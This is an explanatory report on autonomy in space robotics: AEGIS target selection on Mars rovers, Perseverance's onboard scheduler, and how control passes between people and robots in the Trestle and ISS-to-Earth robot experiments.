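Engineers also gave the program more authority in stages. JPL installed AEGIS on Curiosity in October 2015, and in the first tests on Mars it processed pictures and selected targets. Over several months, engineers let it act more on its own choices, until it could point ChemCam and fire the laser. The science team began using it routinely in May 2016.

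### How well it did on Curiosity

The main evidence comes from *AEGIS autonomous targeting for ChemCam on Mars Science Laboratory* (2017), a study led by Francis. The team used AEGIS 54 times in its first 11 months, according to *Software on Mars rover allows it to pick research targets autonomously* (Yirka, 2017). Over the last 2.5 kilometres of driving, on ground new to the rover, AEGIS picked the most desired material more than 93% of the time. The study estimates that without intelligent targeting, the rover would have hit that material about 24% of the time.

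The mission's scientists had chosen outcrop as the most desired material, so the 93% measures how often AEGIS selected what they had asked for. A geologist at the scene might still have preferred another rock. The study is also not independent, because its authors include the people who built AEGIS and put it on the rover.

Blind targeting is a fair baseline because nobody on Earth could have aimed the laser at that point, but it is easy to beat. With only a few dozen runs, a handful of mistakes would have changed the result noticeably, so a later figure is more reliable. According to JPL's project page, AEGIS picked the preferred material more than 86% of the time over its first four years on Curiosity, compared with less than 20% for blind targeting.

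The rover also used its laser more. Yirka reports an increase from 256 to 327 shots a day, or 28%. JPL's page lists a 25% increase, from 255 to 311 shots per sol, although those figures work out to 22%. Both are before-and-after comparisons, so other changes in how the team ran the mission may account for part of the rise.

The extra measurements have also affected what the team studies next. If a site has three kinds of rock and AEGIS has already measured one, the team can concentrate on the other two. On sol 1612, a target AEGIS had picked turned out to have the highest chlorine concentration ChemCam had ever measured, and the scientists followed it up.

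### Half the targets on a long drive

Perseverance began using AEGIS in May 2022, and the program has been most useful when the rover has to cover ground quickly. *AEGIS Autonomous Targeting for the SuperCam Instrument* (Francis, Estlin and colleagues, 2024) describes an 83-sol stretch in which the rover drove 2.44 kilometres between Bunsen Peak and Bright Angel. Driving took up much of the time when people could have chosen targets. The team included AEGIS in 45 of its 48 plans, and people and AEGIS each picked 56 of the 112 targets that SuperCam measured with its laser. In 12 of the plans, AEGIS picked every laser target.

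AEGIS still makes poor choices where rocks are few, small or dark, and sometimes selects a light patch of soil between them. Scientists can still use these measurements because they occasionally study soil on purpose. In a few cases, AEGIS has found no suitable target. Once, AutoNav ended a drive on a slope that tilted the camera up towards the Sun. The glare left very few candidates, and AEGIS rejected them all because it could not measure their distance reliably. The team had not known the rover's exact orientation in advance, so they pointed the camera further from the west on later drives.

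Early results can help the team decide whether to stay. NASA explains that scientists can learn of an unusual composition before the rover moves on. In one case, though, SuperCam data from AEGIS targets showed that the local rocks lacked the chemistry the team was looking for, and the rover left without spending time on a sample.

By 11 May 2026, AEGIS had selected 596 targets on Curiosity and 293 on Perseverance. According to JPL's page, it also selected the target where SuperCam first detected silica-rich material formed by an ancient hot-water system in Jezero crater, a result published in 2025.

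### Rocks that nobody asked for

AEGIS ranks rocks based on a description, so it will tend to miss the unexpected things that explorers also want to find. Wagstaff, Francis and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Novelty-Driven Onboard Targeting for Mars Rovers*, using pictures that Curiosity had already taken. Francis marked the rocks that the science team might have found new or interesting and that had not appeared in earlier navigation pictures. They included light veins, rough textures and plates of eroded rock.

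The researchers took 28 sols on which at least one such rock was in view and compared the top two choices of each method. A perfect method would have found 54 novel rocks. AEGIS found 23 and random choice averaged 14.5. The best method designed to look for novelty found 34. That method divides all the rocks seen so far by randomly chosen properties, and treats a rock as unusual if it takes only a few divisions to separate it from the rest.

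So the objection is right, though AEGIS did better than chance even at a task it was not designed for. The exact numbers depend on one person's judgement of what counts as novel. The novelty methods also chose some targets that a scientist would not have, such as a rock partly covered in sand, where the laser would probably have hit the sand. All these methods judge rocks by their appearance in greyscale images, which may not reveal unusual chemistry. For example, nobody could have ranked the chlorine-rich target by its chlorine before the laser hit it.

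Defenders of AEGIS usually argue that its measurements fill time that would otherwise go to blind shots or go unused, and that people can still pick the unusual rocks the next day. This argument is convincing when the rover stays where it is, but weaker on a long drive, when AEGIS may choose every laser target at a stop before the rover leaves. Wagstaff and colleagues suggest using both methods after each drive, with one target that fits the scientists' profile and one chosen for novelty. That seems a sensible compromise if the rover has the resources for two targets, but when they proposed it they had not yet checked whether their methods would run within the rover's limited memory.

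AEGIS also uses time and energy, so Perseverance's team leaves it out when energy is very short or other work needs the same slot. On Opportunity, people had to reserve time, power and memory for the follow-up pictures in advance, even though AEGIS might find nothing to photograph. The original design included a planner that would have reserved these only after AEGIS found a good target, but it needed more computing power than the rover could spare.

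## How did Perseverance come to schedule its own day?

Since 5 October 2023, software on board Perseverance has decided when most of the rover's activities start, when it heats its motors and when it sleeps. JPL calls this software the Onboard Planner and the whole system, including the tools on Earth, Simple Planner.

AEGIS fills gaps in a rover's day with extra measurements. The Onboard Planner reduces the gaps themselves, which come mostly from cautious planning.

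### Why fixed schedules waste time

Like earlier Mars rovers, Perseverance at first followed a master sequence, a list of commands that fixed when the rover woke up, heated its equipment, started each activity and went back to sleep.

Planners padded these times because an activity that ran too long could cancel the next one and everything that depended on it. People then had to work out what had happened before they could plan again. *Onboard Planning for the Mars 2020 Perseverance Rover* (Gaines, Chien and colleagues, 2022) reports that planners allowed so much time that this happened in fewer than one plan in a hundred.

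That caution left the rover idle. In several of Curiosity's science campaigns, activities finished more than 20% early on average. *In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines, 2024) cites the same study of Curiosity but gives the figure as 28%. On a fixed schedule, a rover that finishes early stays awake until the next start time. Perseverance uses more power when awake than its generator supplies, so waiting also drains the battery.

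Cautious battery forecasts could also make planners cut work. On sol 1170, Curiosity's planners dropped a step in handling a rock sample and shortened some weather measurements because the forecast showed too little charge (Gaines, 2025, *The Mars 2020 OnBoard Planner*). JPL (2022) compared predicted and actual battery levels over 19 sols and found differences of up to 20%.

### Earlier planners in Earth orbit

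Remote Agent's test in 1999 was brief. The first onboard planner in long-term use flew on Earth Observing-1 (EO-1), a NASA satellite that photographed the Earth's surface. Onboard software searched new images for events such as volcanic eruptions and floods. When it detected one, it requested another image of the same place.

A planner called CASPER then revised the schedule to fit the request in. CASPER started from the existing plan, looked for conflicts that the new observation caused, and moved or removed activities until no conflicts were left. This is usually quicker than making a new plan, and it leaves most of the schedule unchanged.

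The software started as a six-month demonstration and became the satellite's main way of operating. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Trusted Autonomy on Mars* (Reich and Chien, 2025) reports that it was used for over 12 years, until 2017. CASPER also ran for 14 months in 2013 and 2014 on IPEX, a small satellite that tested image processing in orbit. In September 2019, engineers tested MEXEC, a combined planner and executive, for about two weeks on ASTERIA, a small space telescope. The Onboard Planner shares some of MEXEC's code for forecasting resources.

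Mars rovers took longer to get a planner. The Spirit and Opportunity mission turned down a 2007 proposal to use CASPER. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Mission Systems Engineering* (Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) reports that Curiosity's designers considered an onboard scheduler but left it out.

The case for an onboard planner was stronger for Perseverance than for Curiosity, because Perseverance had to get more done per sol to collect its samples. Moffi and colleagues report an early estimate that a planner would shorten the rover's main mission by about 70 sols. JPL began work in 2016 and hoped to use the planner within 90 days of landing, but paused the project in April 2020, a few months before launch.

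### What the ground sends

The ground team now sends a plan file instead of a master sequence. The table compares the two, using an example from *Simple Planner on Mars2020 Ground Software* (Connell, Reich and colleagues, 2025).

| Item | Master sequence | Plan file |
|---|---|---|
| Wake-up | 11:42:03 | The planner decides |
| Remote science | 11:54:30 to 13:05:38 | Between 11:30 and 13:30; should take 53 minutes; needs a warm mast and camera |
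| Drive | 13:12:34 to 15:10:21 | After remote science; needs warm wheel motors; not during a radio pass |
| Pictures after the drive | 15:19:50 to 15:53:54 | After the drive; not at the same time as remote science |
| Shutdown | 15:59:12 | The planner decides |

The master sequence reserves 71 minutes for science that should take 53. The plan file gives the expected duration and a time window, so the rover can use the other 18 minutes if it doesn't need them for the science.

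Each activity also has a priority, an estimate of its power use and a cutoff time by which it must end. Ground controllers set the lowest charge the battery may reach and the charge that must remain when the next plan starts.

Dependencies can be strict or loose. Ground operators can require an earlier activity to have succeeded, or just to have finished, even if it failed. They can also let an activity go ahead if the earlier one has finished or was never scheduled. Suppose the rover should take pictures after a drive. If the pictures require a finished drive and the scheduler leaves the drive out, the rover never takes them. With the looser condition, it takes them anyway, and any later activity that depends on the pictures can go ahead too.

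The planner can't create activities, change their content or move the radio passes. Like the earlier master sequence, it starts command sequences that people have written. The rover's other software checks the planner's requests the same way it checks commands from Earth, and fault protection still runs beneath the planner.

### Placing activities one at a time

The scheduler considers activities in order of priority. For each one, it starts with the time window sent from the ground and removes any times that would break a constraint, for example because the rover would draw too much power at once or the battery would run too low. If the rover can be awake and its equipment warm at one of the remaining times, the scheduler places the activity there. It doesn't move activities it has already placed.

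The Onboard Planner can't undo an earlier choice, so it can miss a schedule that would fit everything in. Suppose a one-hour panorama can run at any time between 12:00 and 15:00, and a half-hour film of the sky can run only between 12:00 and 12:30. Both need the mast. If the panorama has the higher priority and the planner places it at 12:00, the film can't run, although delaying the panorama by half an hour would make room for both. Remote Agent's planner could go back and move the panorama. With the Onboard Planner, people have to avoid the problem by giving the film the higher priority. The priorities therefore have to reflect how hard each activity is to schedule as well as how much the team wants it.

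JPL chose a scheduling method that does not revisit earlier choices. Revisiting them could have taken much longer, and the rover's slow main computer has to share its time among about 90 software tasks. Engineers wanted each scheduling run to take less than 30 seconds, and a minute at most. In the first year on Mars, runs averaged 6 seconds.

Scheduling also takes longer when there are more activities. Reich and Chien report that forecasting the battery's charge takes up most of the calculation, and that this part grows with the square of the number of activities. Scheduling 40 activities would therefore take roughly four times as long as scheduling 20. A plan file can hold up to 100, so the scheduler works on a limited number at a time and adds others as the rover completes the first ones.

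Moffi and colleagues say that this "is not an optimal planner". Its designers meant it to remove the largest sources of waste and accepted that some time and energy would still go unused.

### Adjusting the schedule every second

Even 6 seconds is too long to spend on every small delay, so a second program, the plan controller, handles them. It checks the rover's state about once a second and can change activities' start times without making a new schedule. JPL calls this flexible execution.

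If the rover is idle and the next activity is ready, the controller starts it early. If an activity isn't ready at its scheduled time, perhaps because a motor is still cold, the controller delays it. If the delay gets too long, the controller drops that start time and the scheduler looks for another.

The scheduler runs when something bigger changes:

- a new plan takes over, or the rover wakes up
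- an activity fails, or the software cuts it off or gives up on its start time
- an activity ends much earlier or later than expected
- a timer runs out, about once an hour while the rover is awake.

Scheduling takes precedence over AutoNav's calculations, so making a new schedule in the middle of a drive may briefly delay the rover's path planning. Gaines explains that engineers accepted this because flexible execution makes new schedules less frequent. A limit on how often the scheduler can run also protects other programs from repeated interruptions.

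The rover's situation can change while the scheduler is working. If the scheduler took 20 seconds to schedule an activity due to start in 10 seconds, the start time would pass before it finished. It therefore leaves a short period at the beginning of each schedule to the controller and plans only what comes after. Engineers developed a way to adjust this period to the expected calculation time, but decided that the benefit did not justify more code to write and test, so the version on Mars uses a fixed length.

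### Heating and sleep

Gaines calls heating "by far the most complicated part" of the planner. How long a motor or an instrument takes to warm up depends on the temperature when heating starts. A drive moved from noon to early morning needs a longer warm-up and more energy, which may leave too little energy for another activity.

To keep this manageable, the scheduler divides the day into short intervals (10 minutes in Parjan and Gaines's description) and treats the temperature as constant within each. It then looks up the heating time in a table. If two activities need the same part warm, it can keep the heater running between them instead of heating the part twice.

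During the day, the controller compares these forecasts with the actual temperatures. Heating can start later if a motor is warmer than expected. If the motor is colder, heating lasts longer and the activity waits.

The scheduler also sets when the rover sleeps. It keeps the main computer on for activities and radio passes and shuts it down when there is enough time to sleep. Some heaters can run while the rover is asleep, so it doesn't always have to wake early to warm its equipment.

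### One sol with invented numbers

Suppose planners expect a drive to last from 11:30 to 14:00, but it ends 40 minutes early. The mast is already warm, so the rover should take pictures and let AEGIS choose a rock for the laser, then sleep until a radio pass at 17:00.

| Activity | With fixed times | With the Onboard Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Drive | 11:30–13:20 | 11:30–13:20 |
| Waiting | 13:20–14:00 | None |
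| Pictures | 14:00–14:30 | 13:20–13:50 |
| AEGIS and laser | 14:30–15:15 | 13:50–14:35 |
| Sleep | 15:15–17:00 | 14:35–17:00 |
| Radio pass | 17:00 | 17:00 |

When the drive ends early, the controller confirms that imaging can start and begins it within a few seconds. The early finish also triggers a new schedule, which moves the laser work and the start of the rover's sleep earlier but leaves the radio pass at its original time.

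If the rover uses 90 watts more when awake than when asleep, 40 more minutes of sleep save 60 watt-hours:

90 watts × 40/60 hours = 60 watt-hours

With a battery that holds 2,500 watt-hours, that is 2.4% of a full charge.

The rover can save this energy only if ground controllers have given it enough freedom. If scientists had not allowed the laser work to start before 14:30, the rover would have had to wait until then to begin it, and could not have gone to sleep for the night until it was done. The rover might have slept briefly after taking the pictures, but waking up again also takes time and energy.

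### Keeping the order, then changing it

JPL introduced the planner in two releases. The first kept activities in the order people had given them. In *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout*, Waldram (2025) compares this release to an accordion because activities could stretch, shrink and shift but not change places. The flight software already allowed more freedom, but ground tools added constraints to every plan to keep the order, limit how far activities could move and reduce how many ran at once.

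In this release, the rover could save energy only for later sols. Parjan and Gaines report that about 20% of the saved energy went to waste because of limits on the battery's charge.

The second release can use spare energy on the same sol. It can reorder activities within their constraints, let drives run longer, and add activities that ground controllers have marked optional. In the invented sol, it could fit in a 25-minute film of the sky after the laser work and still put the rover to sleep at 15:00, 15 minutes earlier than with fixed times.

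How long the rover can drive depends on how much charge its battery actually has. Planners on Earth have to assume that the battery may run low, so they used to give AutoNav less time than it could often have used. They can now allow a longer drive, with commands that stop it if the charge falls too low or the cutoff time arrives.

Ground controllers have never used some of the planner's features. For example, the software can choose between larger and smaller versions of the same activity, depending on the energy available. Waldram says features like this were not useful enough to justify the work of testing them and preparing people to use them.

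### How much it has helped

*Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2026) reports that by December 2025 the planner had run more than 400 plans covering over 700 sols. These included over 12,000 activities requested by scientists and engineers. The rover revised its schedule about 16 times per sol on average, and Reich and Chien give a range of 5 to 55.

These totals show that the rover depends on the planner for routine work, including sampling, which some people on the mission had thought too complex and risky for the planner. Judging what the planner adds requires knowing what the rover would have done without it.

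In about its first year, the planner added nearly 800 metres to Perseverance's drives, and up to 75 metres to a single drive. The rover drove about 13 kilometres under the planner up to late January 2025, so the gain was roughly 6%. The drive to the rover's parking place for the 2023 solar conjunction went 70 metres further than predicted, which freed a whole sol for other work.

The clearest energy saving came after failed sampling attempts on sols 942 and 947, when the planner shut the rover down early instead of leaving it awake for the rest of the allotted time. Moffi and colleagues say this saved about 1,000 watt-hours, nearly 40% of the battery's charge, so the rover could try again on the next sol instead of spending it recharging.

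*Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025) describes an informal analysis of more than 300 sols in which 96% of optional activities ran successfully, adding about 7.7% to the rover's other activities. The team often uses this option for short observations of the atmosphere, which are fairly easy to fit in. The high success rate suggests that the forecasts on Earth are still too cautious and that planners could ask for more.

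The planner has also improved some data. SHERLOC, an instrument that identifies minerals and organic molecules, works best within a narrow temperature range, and the old schedules often overheated it. The planner can start heating it later on a warm day. But SHERLOC has so little thermal margin that its heating time can vary less than that of most equipment, so the team has to restrict the planner when using the instrument. In another case, the rover filmed dust devils two hours earlier than planned, at a better time for seeing them.

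Before the planner came into use, *Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2023) forecast that the planner could reduce energy use by up to 20% and complete some science campaigns in 25% fewer sols. The results above are consistent with a useful gain, but they come from particular drives, failures and activities and can't confirm either percentage. Chien, Francis and Gaines (2026), in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*, write that idle time has fallen "significantly". These assessments all come from people who built or run the system, and the terrain, the season and the rover's tasks have changed along with its software.

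Saving energy has also proved easier than using it. When the battery is nearly full, the planner keeps the rover awake to prevent charging past the limit. Waldram notes that this drains the battery more than letting the power system dispose of the excess energy would. The team has responded by adding optional activities and planning to let the battery run lower, to make room for the energy the planner saves.

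### What controllers gave up

With a master sequence, the plan on Earth was a good guide to what the rover would do and when. Now the timing on board "can vary greatly from the ground schedule", as Connell and colleagues put it. The team knows which activities it has allowed and the earliest and latest times for each, but not exactly when each will run.

Engineers first thought they would need to predict the full range of ways a day could go. Gaines and colleagues describe a prototype that simulated the same plan many times with different durations and displayed the outcomes. The mission eventually chose a simpler approach, simulating the most likely sol and relying on time windows, dependencies and the rover's own protections to keep the other possible sols acceptable.

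Hazelrig and colleagues argue that this is usually enough, because the team limits how much can change. For example, the rover won't drill a rock instead of making a planned drive. The outcomes differ mostly in when activities start, which is much easier to check than a range of different missions.

The simulation can still be wrong because it has to use predicted temperatures and battery levels. Planners on Earth sometimes leave optional activities out of the energy forecast, since the rover will check its actual charge before starting one. They can therefore send activities that would exceed the limits if the forecast included them, and the onboard planner schedules them only if the rover has enough energy.

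After the sol, the rover sends back a summary of each schedule, with the state of every activity and the starting conditions. Engineers can feed those conditions into a copy of the scheduling code on Earth and follow each step that led to the result, so the rover doesn't have to use up the radio link sending a record of every option the scheduler tried. Another tool updates the plan with the actual times of events, and the team starts the next plan from this version.

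Operators still had to learn what to expect from the planner. It usually starts activities as early as it can, even if that wastes energy, while an experienced operator might assume it would delay an activity to save heat. Hazelrig and colleagues describe training operators to expect an early start about nine times out of ten, and building a tool that adjusts the time windows to save energy before the plan leaves Earth. They also say that the rover can seem to disobey the laws of physics because operators can't see some of the workarounds in the heating software.

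The new process has not slowed planning. By March 2025, the shift for a single-sol plan averaged less than six hours, about an hour shorter than when the onboard planner came into use.

The planner has had faults, though few have stopped the rover's work. Gaines counts five reports of flaws in the planner's flight software in its first year, two of which involved the loss of an activity. The mission kept the old master sequence in case the planner caused too much trouble. It has since used that sequence for solar conjunction, software updates and recovery from safe mode, but by September 2025 no problem with the planner had forced it to switch back.

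## How do people and assembly robots hand control back and forth?

People and assembly robots can hand control back and forth if the job is split into small tasks. A person can then take over one task while the robots carry on with the rest. Engineers call this sliding autonomy. Carnegie Mellon University tested it in Trestle, a NASA-funded project in which three robots joined beams. Trestle was a laboratory study and did not fly in space.

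Perseverance's operators set the limits of its planner before the day's work starts, but under sliding autonomy, the division of work between people and robots can change during a task. *MOSAIC* (2026), which describes software for teams of exploration robots, calls this scalable autonomy and defines it as a level of human involvement that can go up or down at any time.

Trestle's engineers had large structures in mind, such as kilometre-wide solar power arrays in orbit. In *Coordinated Multiagent Teams and Sliding Autonomy for Large-Scale Assembly*, Sellner, Heger and colleagues imagine many teams of robots building different parts of an array while a few people on Earth oversee them all. Those few people could not steer every robot by hand, which is how operators use the two-armed robot on the International Space Station (ISS) to change batteries and replace cameras, according to *A Methodology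 to Assess the Human Factors Associated with Lunar Teleoperated Assembly* (2020).

### Three robots and a square of beams

The robots had to build a square from four beams and four corner pieces, called nodes. The nodes stood on casters to roughly imitate weightlessness, so an unsupported node would roll away if a robot pushed a beam into it.

Each robot had one job. The Crane lowered a hollow frame onto a node to hold the node still. The Mobile Manipulator, an arm on a wheeled base, picked up beams with an electromagnet and pushed them into the nodes. The Roving Eye carried the cameras that the other two relied on. It located objects by reading bar codes stuck to them.

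To build one side, the Crane braced a node and the Mobile Manipulator inserted one end of a beam. The Crane and the Roving Eye then moved to the other end, and the robots repeated the process. On their own, the robots took an average of 7.3 minutes per side and succeeded 75% of the time. If success on each side is independent of the others, the chance of finishing a whole square without a failure is about 32% (0.75⁴).

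### Handing over half a task

The control software had two working layers. The lower one ran the motors and cameras and reacted quickly to changes. The upper one, the executive, tracked the tasks and started each one when those it depended on were finished. The design also included a planner, but the engineers had not built it yet, so the robots always followed the same order of work.

The executive split nearly every task into an action part, which does the work, and a monitoring part, which detects failures and determines when the task is finished. A person could take over either part. For example, the Mobile Manipulator was good at pushing a beam into a node, but the gap between them was about the same size as the errors in the camera measurements, so the software sometimes could not detect whether the beam was in. A person watching the video often could, so in that case the person took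 over the monitoring while the robot kept control of the action.

The division of work was reversed when the Roving Eye lost sight of a bar code. The software searched blindly in a grid pattern, while a person could guess where to look but could not tell when the software had recognised the code. The person therefore aimed the camera, while the software kept control of the robot's wheels and reported when it had found the code.

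The other robots also had to detect when the person had finished. If an operator used the Crane to brace a node, the Roving Eye kept tracking the Crane, and the Mobile Manipulator approached with its beam once the node was braced. This worked only if the operator roughly followed the software's plan. Doing an extra task first or undoing earlier work would break the coordination, because the software could not replan.

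### Two rules for starting a handover

Sellner and colleagues tested two versions of sliding autonomy, which differ in who may start a handover:

- In **system-initiative** sliding autonomy, the robots can ask for help when a task fails or when past results suggest that the operator would do it better. The operator cannot interrupt them.
- In **mixed-initiative** sliding autonomy, the robots can ask for help in the same way, and the operator can also take over a task, or just its action or monitoring part, without being asked.

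Engineers can also assign some tasks to a person before the work begins. The Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *TRESTLE* page lists this option along with the other two.

The system-initiative version suits an operator who has other work to do. But the operator can't interrupt the robots, so a mission that followed the European standard would probably need a separate stop command.

### What 120 attempts showed

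The team compared both versions against full autonomy and against teleoperation, in which a person steers the robots throughout. Each attempt consisted of building one side of the square. Two operators each made 12 attempts by teleoperation, 16 with system initiative and 20 with mixed initiative, in random order. The robots made another 24 attempts alone, for a total of 120.

Operators sat with their backs to the robots and saw only video from one camera and a computer drawing of the parts. In the system-initiative runs, their screens were off and they did another task until a sound signaled that the robots needed help. After each run, they filled in the NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire about mental demand, effort and frustration.

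| Mode | Attempts | Success rate | Average time per side | Reported workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full autonomy | 24 | 75% | 7.3 minutes | No operator |
| System initiative | 32 | Generally between 75% and 96% | At most 8.2 minutes | The operators disagreed |
| Mixed initiative | 40 | Generally between 75% and 96% | At most 8.2 minutes | About half that of teleoperation |
| Teleoperation | 24 | 96% | 12.2 to 15.2 minutes | Highest |

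Sellner and colleagues conclude that sliding autonomy combines the speed of autonomous robots with the reliability of teleoperation. The evidence for speed is strong, since teleoperation took 1.5 to 2 times as long as any other mode. The averages exclude failed attempts, which favours the modes that failed more often, but this does not change the modes' order by speed. If the robots working alone had to restart after each failure, and a failure took as long as a success, they would need about 9.7 minutes per completed side.

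The evidence for reliability is weaker. The 96% success rate is 23 successes in 24 attempts, compared with 18 for full autonomy. If the two modes were equally reliable, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten. One of the two operators also did no better under system initiative than the robots did alone. Robots can ask for help only with failures they detect, so system initiative adds little if they miss most failures.

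Both operators were members of the project, so the results apply to people who know the robots very well. The team had wanted to use outsiders, but after 14 hours of training the novices were still three times slower than the experts.

### The cost in attention

Mixed initiative improved reliability because the operators watched the robots constantly. The project's purpose was to let one person oversee more than one team, and an operator who watches one team constantly cannot do that. One operator was also slightly slower in this mode than under system initiative. The difference was small enough to be chance, but Sellner and colleagues suggest the operator may have stepped in when the robots would have been faster.

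System initiative frees the operator to do something else, but the interruptions are a drawback. The software sends more requests to skilled operators because they outperform the robots on more tasks. One operator reported a low workload in this mode, while the other found it frustrating, probably because of constant interruptions. In *Human-Robot Teams for Large-Scale Assembly*, a later summary of the project, Simmons, Singh and colleagues say that operators who only answered requests had a much lower workload than those who had to watch. That claim is too confident, given that there were only two operators and they disagreed.

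A person called in from other work must also find out what has happened. In a second experiment, 32 people played a video game between trials, then watched a recording of a failed docking and identified which of seven faults had occurred. They answered fastest with 5 to 10 seconds of recording from the Roving Eye's camera plus the computer drawing. They were most accurate with 20 seconds, and extra camera views also improved accuracy. Speed has to be weighed against accuracy, because a wrong diagnosis can waste more time than a quick answer saves.

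### How the software decides when to ask

Before each attempt, Trestle's software chose whether the robots or the person would go next, rather than always calling a person after the robots had tried twice. It estimated how long the task would take with each choice and picked the faster one. The estimates came from records of how each task had gone before, kept separately for the robots and for each operator.

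For the robots, the calculation is:

expected time = P × success time + (1 − P) × (failure time + best expected time afterwards)

P is the chance that the attempt succeeds. The last term is the result of the same comparison after one more failure. The software estimates all these values from earlier attempts that followed the same number of failures, because in the team's experience a robot that has failed once is more likely to fail again.

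Suppose the Mobile Manipulator has to dock a beam, and the records show the following invented values:

- On a first attempt, it succeeds 80% of the time. A success takes 60 seconds and a failure 120.
- After one failure, it succeeds 40% of the time. A success takes 80 seconds and a failure 150.
- The operator always succeeds, in 150 seconds, including the time to see what is wrong.

After one failure, a second attempt by the robot, with the operator taking over if it fails, would take 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × (150 + 150) = 212 seconds on average. The operator would take 150 seconds, so the robot should ask for help at that point. A first attempt by the robot, with the operator taking over if it fails, would take 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × (120 + 150) = 102 seconds on average. This is less than the operator's 150, so the robot should try once before asking for help.

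The records change as people learn. For a new operator, the software fits a curve to that person's times so far to predict the next one. After about 15 to 20 attempts at a task, when the times have levelled off, it uses their average instead.

Sellner and colleagues describe three weaknesses in this method. The software could ask one operator for help with several tasks at once, because it did not track what that operator was already doing. If one side failed near the end of a task and the other finished the small piece that remained, the software credited the second with a very fast success. And an operator who had taken over a task could not easily give it back, because the software would repeat its comparison, choose the operator again and return the task. The team considered letting the operator refuse, which seems essential if the person is supposed to be in charge.

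### What a long delay does to the comparison

Trestle's operators were in the same room as the robots, so the experiments did not test the effects of signal delay. The same calculation shows what would happen at Mars.

Suppose the robot has failed once and a request for help now adds a 40-minute signal round trip to Earth. The operator's time rises from 150 seconds to 2,550, even if the operator is waiting at the desk and the first set of commands works. Trying again first would take 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × (150 + 2,550) = 1,652 seconds on average, including the operator's help if the second attempt fails, so the robot should now try again before asking. With these values, asking straight away is faster only if help takes less than 305 seconds, or about five minutes.

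If an answer takes a day, as is common for a Mars rover, the calculation favours another attempt even when the chance of success is 1 in 500. A robot that followed it literally would push a jammed beam into a node hundreds of times while nobody could stop it.

The calculation goes wrong because it counts only time. An attempt with a 40% chance of saving a day saves 0.4 of a day on average. But if each failed attempt has a 1% chance of damage that would delay the mission by 100 days, the expected loss is 0.6 × 0.01 × 100 = 0.6 of a day, so the robot should stop and ask for help. Sellner and colleagues suggested adding the cost of repairs and labour to the model but left this for later work. Mission designers already weigh damage heavily, which is why a spacecraft in safe mode stops and waits for instructions from the ground.

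Whether a robot can safely wait also depends on the state in which it stops. In *Cosmic Troubleshooting*, Filthaut, Murray-Rust and colleagues (2024) distinguish planning errors, where the robot finds no way to do what it was told and stays still, from execution errors, where something goes wrong as it moves. A robot that has not moved can usually wait a day without harm, but one holding a half-inserted beam may not be able to. A robot far from Earth should therefore, if possible, ask its operators before starting a doubtful task.

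Delay also rules out some kinds of help. Leidner (2023), of the German Aerospace Center (DLR), notes that a 3-second delay already makes it difficult to steer a robot arm directly. At Mars, mixed initiative would lose most of its value because the operator would step in too late. System initiative would still work, but slowly.

Delay matters less when instructions leave the movement to the robot. Simmons and colleagues planned to let operators tell the robots to use a different node or build the left side first, and then immediately return control to them. Moll's *A General Framework for Remote Command and Control of Robots in Space* describes commercial software in which a robot plans a movement and an operator checks a preview before the robot carries it out. At Mars, each approval would still add a round-trip signal delay.

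### Commanding Rollin' Justin from orbit

Another way to shorten the wait is to bring the person closer. An astronaut in orbit around Mars could answer a robot on the surface within a second or so. DLR and ESA tested this in 2017 and 2018 in the METERON SUPVIS Justin experiment, with the Earth standing in for Mars. Astronauts on the ISS commanded Rollin' Justin, a humanoid robot on wheels, in a model Martian solar farm near Munich. *The Robot as an Avatar or Co-worker?* (Lii, Riecke and colleagues, 2018) reports a round-trip delay of about 0.8 seconds.

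The astronauts did not steer the robot's arms. Schmaus, Leidner and colleagues, in *Continued Advances in Supervised Autonomy User Interface Design for METERON SUPVIS Justin*, describe how they gave commands instead:

1. Justin identified the objects around it and used stored descriptions of each to work out what it could currently do with them.
2. Controllers on the ground filtered this list to the commands that the mission needed.
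3. The astronaut tapped an object in the robot's live video on a tablet and chose a command, such as cleaning a solar panel.
4. Justin planned the movements and carried them out.

The tablet also drew the outline of each object where the robot calculated it to be. If the outlines did not match the video, the astronaut knew the robot needed recalibrating before it touched anything.

In this arrangement, ground controllers decided which commands were available, the astronaut chose among them, and the robot worked out the details.

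In the first two sessions, four astronauts completed every task, including some they had not trained for. In the third, in August 2018, the astronaut Alexander Gerst worked largely without contact with the ground crew. DLR's *So far and yet so near* (2018) reports that he had the robot Justin service a solar unit and build a receiving station. When one of the station's modules appeared to catch fire in a simulated emergency, he had Justin replace it.

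These sessions show that a person can direct a complicated robot with short commands and a small screen. Unlike Trestle, the experiment did not compare this approach with teleoperation, so it does not show how much better the approach is. The astronauts could choose Justin's next action but could not take over its arm, so control did not shift between them and the robot. All four astronauts in the first two sessions asked for more choice, including broader commands that would combine several actions and simple ones, such as opening a hand, for problems the robot could not solve.

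Earlier experiments from the ISS divided the work differently. In 2009, an astronaut sent command files to a Canadian rover on Earth and could not intervene after sending a file, much as with a Mars rover. The astronaut completed six command sequences in three hours. In 2013, three astronauts took turns operating K10, a NASA rover that set up a mock radio telescope in California, and could watch it and intervene. *Science on the Lunar Surface Facilitated by Low Latency Telerobotics* (2017) reports that the rover was in use more than half the time and that every intervention succeeded.

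### Four robots and one astronaut

A later DLR and ESA experiment, Surface Avatar, gave astronauts the mixture that Justin's operators had asked for. In its last session, on 24 July 2025, the astronaut Jonny Kim commanded four robots in Germany from the ISS. ESA's *Human minds, robotic hands* describes how he left the four-legged robot Spot to find and collect sample containers by itself. Meanwhile, he used direct control and ready-made commands to have Justin load the containers into a lander.

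Spot failed to grasp one container, detected the failure and succeeded on a second try. Because the container was light and the astronaut was less than a second or two away, Spot could retry or ask for help with little risk or delay. A second robot dog, Bert, then reported a damaged leg in a simulated fault, and Kim had to retrain its walking software before it could continue. DLR (2025) reports that an AI chatbot trained for the experiment helped Kim during the session.

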